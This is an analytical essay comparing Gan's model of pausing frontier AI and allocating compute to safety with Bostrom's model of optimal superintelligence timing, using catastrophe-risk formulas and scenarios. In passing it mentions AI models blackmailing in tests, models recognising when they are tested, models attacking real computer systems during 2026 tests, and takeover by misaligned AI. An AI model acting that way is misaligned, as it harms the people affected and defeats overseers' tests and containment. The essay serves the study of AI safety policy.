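At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so the value is 0.117. The table shows how this value changes during a full-speed takeoff. The later rows are calculated from Gan's formulas.

| Month | Hazard ahead (A) | Hazard removed (mA) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of a month (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 15.1 | 1.04 | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.036 |
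| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value turns negative at month 15.9. By then the company has a model that is dangerous to keep running, and less of the takeoff remains in which new knowledge could reduce the danger. The change comes late because AI advances through the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which contain three-quarters of the danger.

A longer pause brings diminishing returns, because each month's research has less danger left to remove. A pause of δ months lowers H by

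v × (1 − e^(−mδ))/m.

For 12 months the second factor is 7.48, so a pause at the start lowers H by 0.875, to 0.51. That leaves a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if safety research keeps its usual 5 per cent of the company's computing power. If the company also moves the 50 per cent it had been using for capability research into safety, the risk falls to 15 per cent. Safety research then has 11 times as much computing power but progresses only 2.16 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of normal progress needs no dedicated computing power and the other half rises with the square root of computing power.

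### Judgments in place of measurements

These percentages rest on judgments rather than data. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent risk. It also judged that the total risk would fall to about 40 per cent if outside assessors could cap each company's risk. Gan treated such a cap as equivalent to a 12-month pause and chose m to give the same 40 per cent. Because that figure is an input to the calculation, it isn't evidence that a pause would work.

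Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers can measure how much a kind of training reduces blackmail in a test, but they don't know how to convert the improvement into a value for m, especially for a model that can recognise the test.

Gan's result is very sensitive to this number. Suppose the risk at full speed is still 75 per cent but safety research is half as productive as Gan assumed. By the same formula, the pause that would have left a 15 per cent risk leaves 38 per cent, or 68 per cent if research is a tenth as productive. Other people also put the danger at full speed far lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent.

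If safety research achieved nothing, some ways of slowing down would increase the risk. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer at each dangerous level without learning how to make that level safer. Making researchers use older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay would come near the end.

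An early pause would still lower the risk by 4.7 points in this case, because the company's computing power keeps growing while it waits, so it passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. That benefit is doubtful, because Gan assumes a faster advance adds no step risk. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused during a pause could cause a very fast takeoff afterwards, leaving people less time to notice problems.

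### When a later pause would be better

Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout the takeoff, and that what researchers learn from early models protects later models just as well as early ones. Both assumptions favour starting early. In practice, researchers might learn more from stronger models, and early lessons might stop applying.

A company that delays its pause gains any extra protection that later research provides, but loses the protection that earlier research would have given in the meantime. It may also have to pause with a more dangerous model. Gan used four combinations of assumptions to calculate the best starting date for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its computing power for capability research to safety.

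| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting clearly helps only when productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, and even then it lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points. Under Gan's original assumptions, by the same formulas, a company that waited until month 9.2 would face a risk of about 24 per cent after its pause instead of 15. A company that doesn't know which combination is true therefore has less to lose by starting early.

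The starting date also matters less than how long the knowledge lasts. Losing half of it roughly doubles the remaining risk, whatever date the company chooses. A company planning an early pause should therefore use it mainly for work that is likely to apply to later models, rather than for fixing faults in the current one.

### Promising a limit on risk and a limit on delay

A government may want to cap the monthly hazard without losing the lead to a rival country. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore requires that no level of capability arrive more than 12 months late. The monthly hazard must stay below 4.9 per cent for three companies combined, or about 1.6 per cent each.

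Whether both promises are possible depends on how productive safety research is. The regulator in Gan's model knows the danger but not how quickly research can reduce it, unlike the regulators in the models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Koh and Sanguanmoo.

Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times to meet the cap. If a company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The government allows 30 months, the normal 18 plus the extra 12. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumed, using all the computing power for safety for the full 30 months would not be enough.

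Gan found a plan that comes close to this limit by front-loading safety as far as possible. The company does only safety research for the first 12 months, then develops AI along the path it would otherwise have followed. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only one-eighth of it instead of half, which leaves the rest for safety research. Under this plan, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed level, and the remaining risk at that level is 8 per cent.

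Customers would receive nothing for two and a half years. Gan reports this as a loss of 13 per cent of the services they would have received over five years, which makes it sound milder than it is. The calculation also assumes that the company's computing power keeps growing as usual, with no explanation of how a company with no paying customers would buy the chips.

Better evidence would greatly reduce the services that customers lose under the plan. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumed, the company could begin development after 7.5 months and give customers 39 per cent of its computing power. Customers would lose 4.1 per cent of five-year services, and the risk would again be about 8 per cent. Research on how to measure safety progress should therefore come before a government commits to both limits.

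### When to use safety compute

A company can also do more safety research without a pause by providing less service to customers. In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), customers give up a fixed 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. Capability research keeps half of the company's computing power, so every new level of AI arrives on its usual date and only the timing of the safety research changes.

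If the company raises the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 per cent to a constant 14.8 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 per cent. If it instead starts with more than a third and gradually reduces the share, the risk falls to 51.0 per cent at the same cost to customers. A simpler plan, which starts at 25.8 per cent and later drops to the usual 5 per cent, achieves most of that gain and leaves a risk of 52.1 per cent.

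Early safety research protects more of the takeoff. It also takes less away from customers, because the same share of the company's computing power provides fewer and poorer services at the start than later. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the best front-loaded plan lowers it to about 14 per cent.

"Front-loaded" describes the share of computing power given to safety research, measured against AI's progress. In the best plan, that share returns to its usual 5 per cent halfway through the capability range, which in Gan's scenario is month 15 of 18. In the simpler plan, it returns to 5 per cent at about month 12. Because total computing power doubles every six months, a constant 25.8 per cent share gives safety research nearly four times as much computing power at the end of that first year as at the start. A company following either plan would keep expanding its safety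 research for most of the takeoff.

The advice reverses if safety research becomes more productive quickly enough. Let λ be the current hazard, A the hazard still ahead, G the growth rate of computing power, r the discount rate and q the growth rate of the quality of AI services. The company should shift computing power towards safety over time, relative to customers, only if the productivity of safety research grows faster than

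λ/A + G/2 − r + q/2.

The first term reflects how quickly the danger that research could prevent is passing, and the others reflect how quickly the services that customers give up are gaining value. Gan halves the growth of computing power and quality because doubling either one raises the value of services by less than 50%.

In Gan's scenario, computing power and the discount rate alone mean that safety productivity must grow by more than 5.5 per cent a month before the advice can reverse. If productivity rises steadily with AI's capability, it must increase more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff before the advice can reverse at any point.

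The condition depends on some debatable assumptions. Gan's calculation assumes that safety progress depends on the share of computing power that researchers receive, so they learn no more from one-tenth of a huge data centre than from one-tenth of a small one. If they could learn more from the larger amount, the case for starting early would be weaker. Gan also gives services to customers the same weight throughout. Economists such as Charles Jones instead assume that people value extra consumption less as they grow richer, and find that a society should devote more to safety over time.

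Uncertainty about how productive safety research is affects the best schedule less than it affects the final risk. Gan compared constant shares of computing power for safety under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten where safety research did not also make AI more capable, a share chosen in advance came within 0.28 percentage points of the best choice with full knowledge. A company can therefore know fairly well how to divide its computing power even if it has very little idea how safe the result will be. Choosing in advance fell further short when safety research also sped up capability research, because the company then couldn't tell how much safety work was too much.

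It is sometimes better to take computing power for safety work from capability research than from customers. Doing so delays stronger AI, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait for better services. When half of the company's computing power is in capability research, customers are usually the better source if they can use all the computing power that becomes free at the end. Capability research becomes the better source when its share exceeds about 64 per cent. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 per cent.

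When the company makes larger sacrifices, the best plan slows capability research mainly at the start. If customers give up 69 per cent of takeoff services instead of 11.5 per cent, front-loading safety alone leaves a risk of 30 per cent. Slowing capability research as well lowers the risk to 21 per cent. Early slowing delays every later level of AI, but the model the company has during the delay is still fairly safe.

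### Bostrom's case for hurrying before a pause

Nick Bostrom recommends nearly the opposite order. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human aims might cure most of what kills them. People it could have saved may therefore die during a delay, even if the delay makes AI safer.

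The argument counts only the interests of people alive today. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it immediately carried a probability x of killing everyone, it would lengthen the average life whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

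Few people would want to launch at such odds if waiting could improve them, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. Let a be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), b the rate with it (1/1,400) and g the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk of launching. People should wait until that risk has fallen to

(a − b)/(a + g).

With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, this is about 19 per cent. The wait is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent and eight months if it starts at 20 per cent.

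Very slow and very fast safety progress both shorten the wait. When progress is slow, waiting brings little benefit, and when it is fast, most of the benefit comes early. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers build AGI, because they can then study the actual system and use it to help with the research. He calls this a "safety windfall" and advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment.

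The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for eight scenarios. In one, AGI is five years away. The risk falls by 5 per cent a year until AGI arrives, then at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then by 25 per cent over the following year. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 16 months with AGI, compared with less than a quarter in the five years before.

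If the risk today is 20 per cent, the best pause in this scenario lasts about nine months. At 50 per cent it lasts 16 months, and at 95 per cent it lasts five years. When people can also choose how soon to build AGI, at 50 per cent risk they should skip the five years, pause for 16 months and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. At 80 per cent, they should use the full five years and then pause for more than two.

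Safety tests would make the schedule more flexible. Bostrom added tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk, so a very dangerous system would usually fail several times. In the five-year scenario, tests lengthened the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowered the risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In other scenarios, the tests allowed an earlier launch. The benefit depends on whether decision-makers are willing to keep waiting after a bad result.

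### Why Gan and Bostrom disagree

The largest difference is in when safety research becomes productive. Bostrom models a burst of safety progress after AGI that is 11 to 23 times as fast as progress before it, far above the 3.16-fold increase needed to reverse front-loading in Gan's calculation. Gan assumes that, from the day AI can automate programming, each month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of later hazard. This compounds to 64 per cent over a year, close to the 70 per cent yearly rate that Bostrom expects only after AGI exists.

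So Gan's early pause and Bostrom's late one may be closer in time than they seem. If the burst of safety progress begins with automated programming, a company should pause then, even if full AGI is still a year or two away. If it begins only when researchers have the final system, pausing earlier would use up the pause while research is still slow. Neither paper has data on when safety progress accelerates.

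They also disagree about what is dangerous while the company waits. Bostrom treats AGI as safe until people launch it, so the danger of a late pause comes from ordinary disease and accidents. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model is dangerous as soon as it exists. Near the end of the takeoff, its state risk alone has a hazard of about 0.6 a month, even after the usual safety research. If the company could contain the model reliably, w would be close to zero and a late pause would be much more useful. AI models attacked real computer systems during several tests in 2026, so reliable containment may be hard.

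Gan's and Bostrom's models also differ in when the danger ends. Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger is over once AI surpasses top experts without a catastrophe, perhaps because that AI can help align its successors. Knowledge gained at the very end is then no use, because there is no danger left to reduce. Bostrom places all the danger at the launch, after the pause, so even knowledge gained late in the pause can reduce it. Gan reports that late delay also becomes worthwhile in versions of the model where the danger continues.

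If Gan's figures were right and every catastrophe killed everyone, even someone who cared only about people alive today should strongly support Gan's early 12-month pause. By those figures, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. Under Bostrom's assumptions, the average person has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during a year's delay.

When the risk is small, the decision to pause depends on whether future generations count. If the risk at full speed were 2 per cent, the same pause could lower it by less than 2 percentage points, and the people alive today whom Bostrom considers would do better to go ahead. Someone who also counts future generations might still wait, because extinction would prevent all of those future lives while a year's delay would prevent very few. Bostrom says he left this view out to keep the paper to a manageable length, and that anyone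 choosing the best date would have to consider it.

Among people alive today, the old and the seriously ill gain most from an early launch because they may not survive a delay, while healthy young people have time to wait for better odds. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier date. Many old people would presumably also consider their grandchildren, though he points out that young people care about their grandparents too.

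Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent a year probably overstates the harm of a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. He chose the higher rate to match an average of 40 remaining years, but most of today's population will die towards the end of that period. If the death rate in his formula is 0.8 per cent, people should at first wait until the risk falls to about 6 per cent, instead of 19. The acceptable risk would then rise as they aged.

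Neither calculation includes much about who would carry out the pause. Gan assumes that the company obeys the rule and that a rival needs a year to catch up. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead, since this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead is currently only a few months, which may be too short for the pause he recommends. A government could enforce a longer pause, at the risk of driving the work abroad or into the military, or of making the pause permanent. He also warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse another one when it would do more good.
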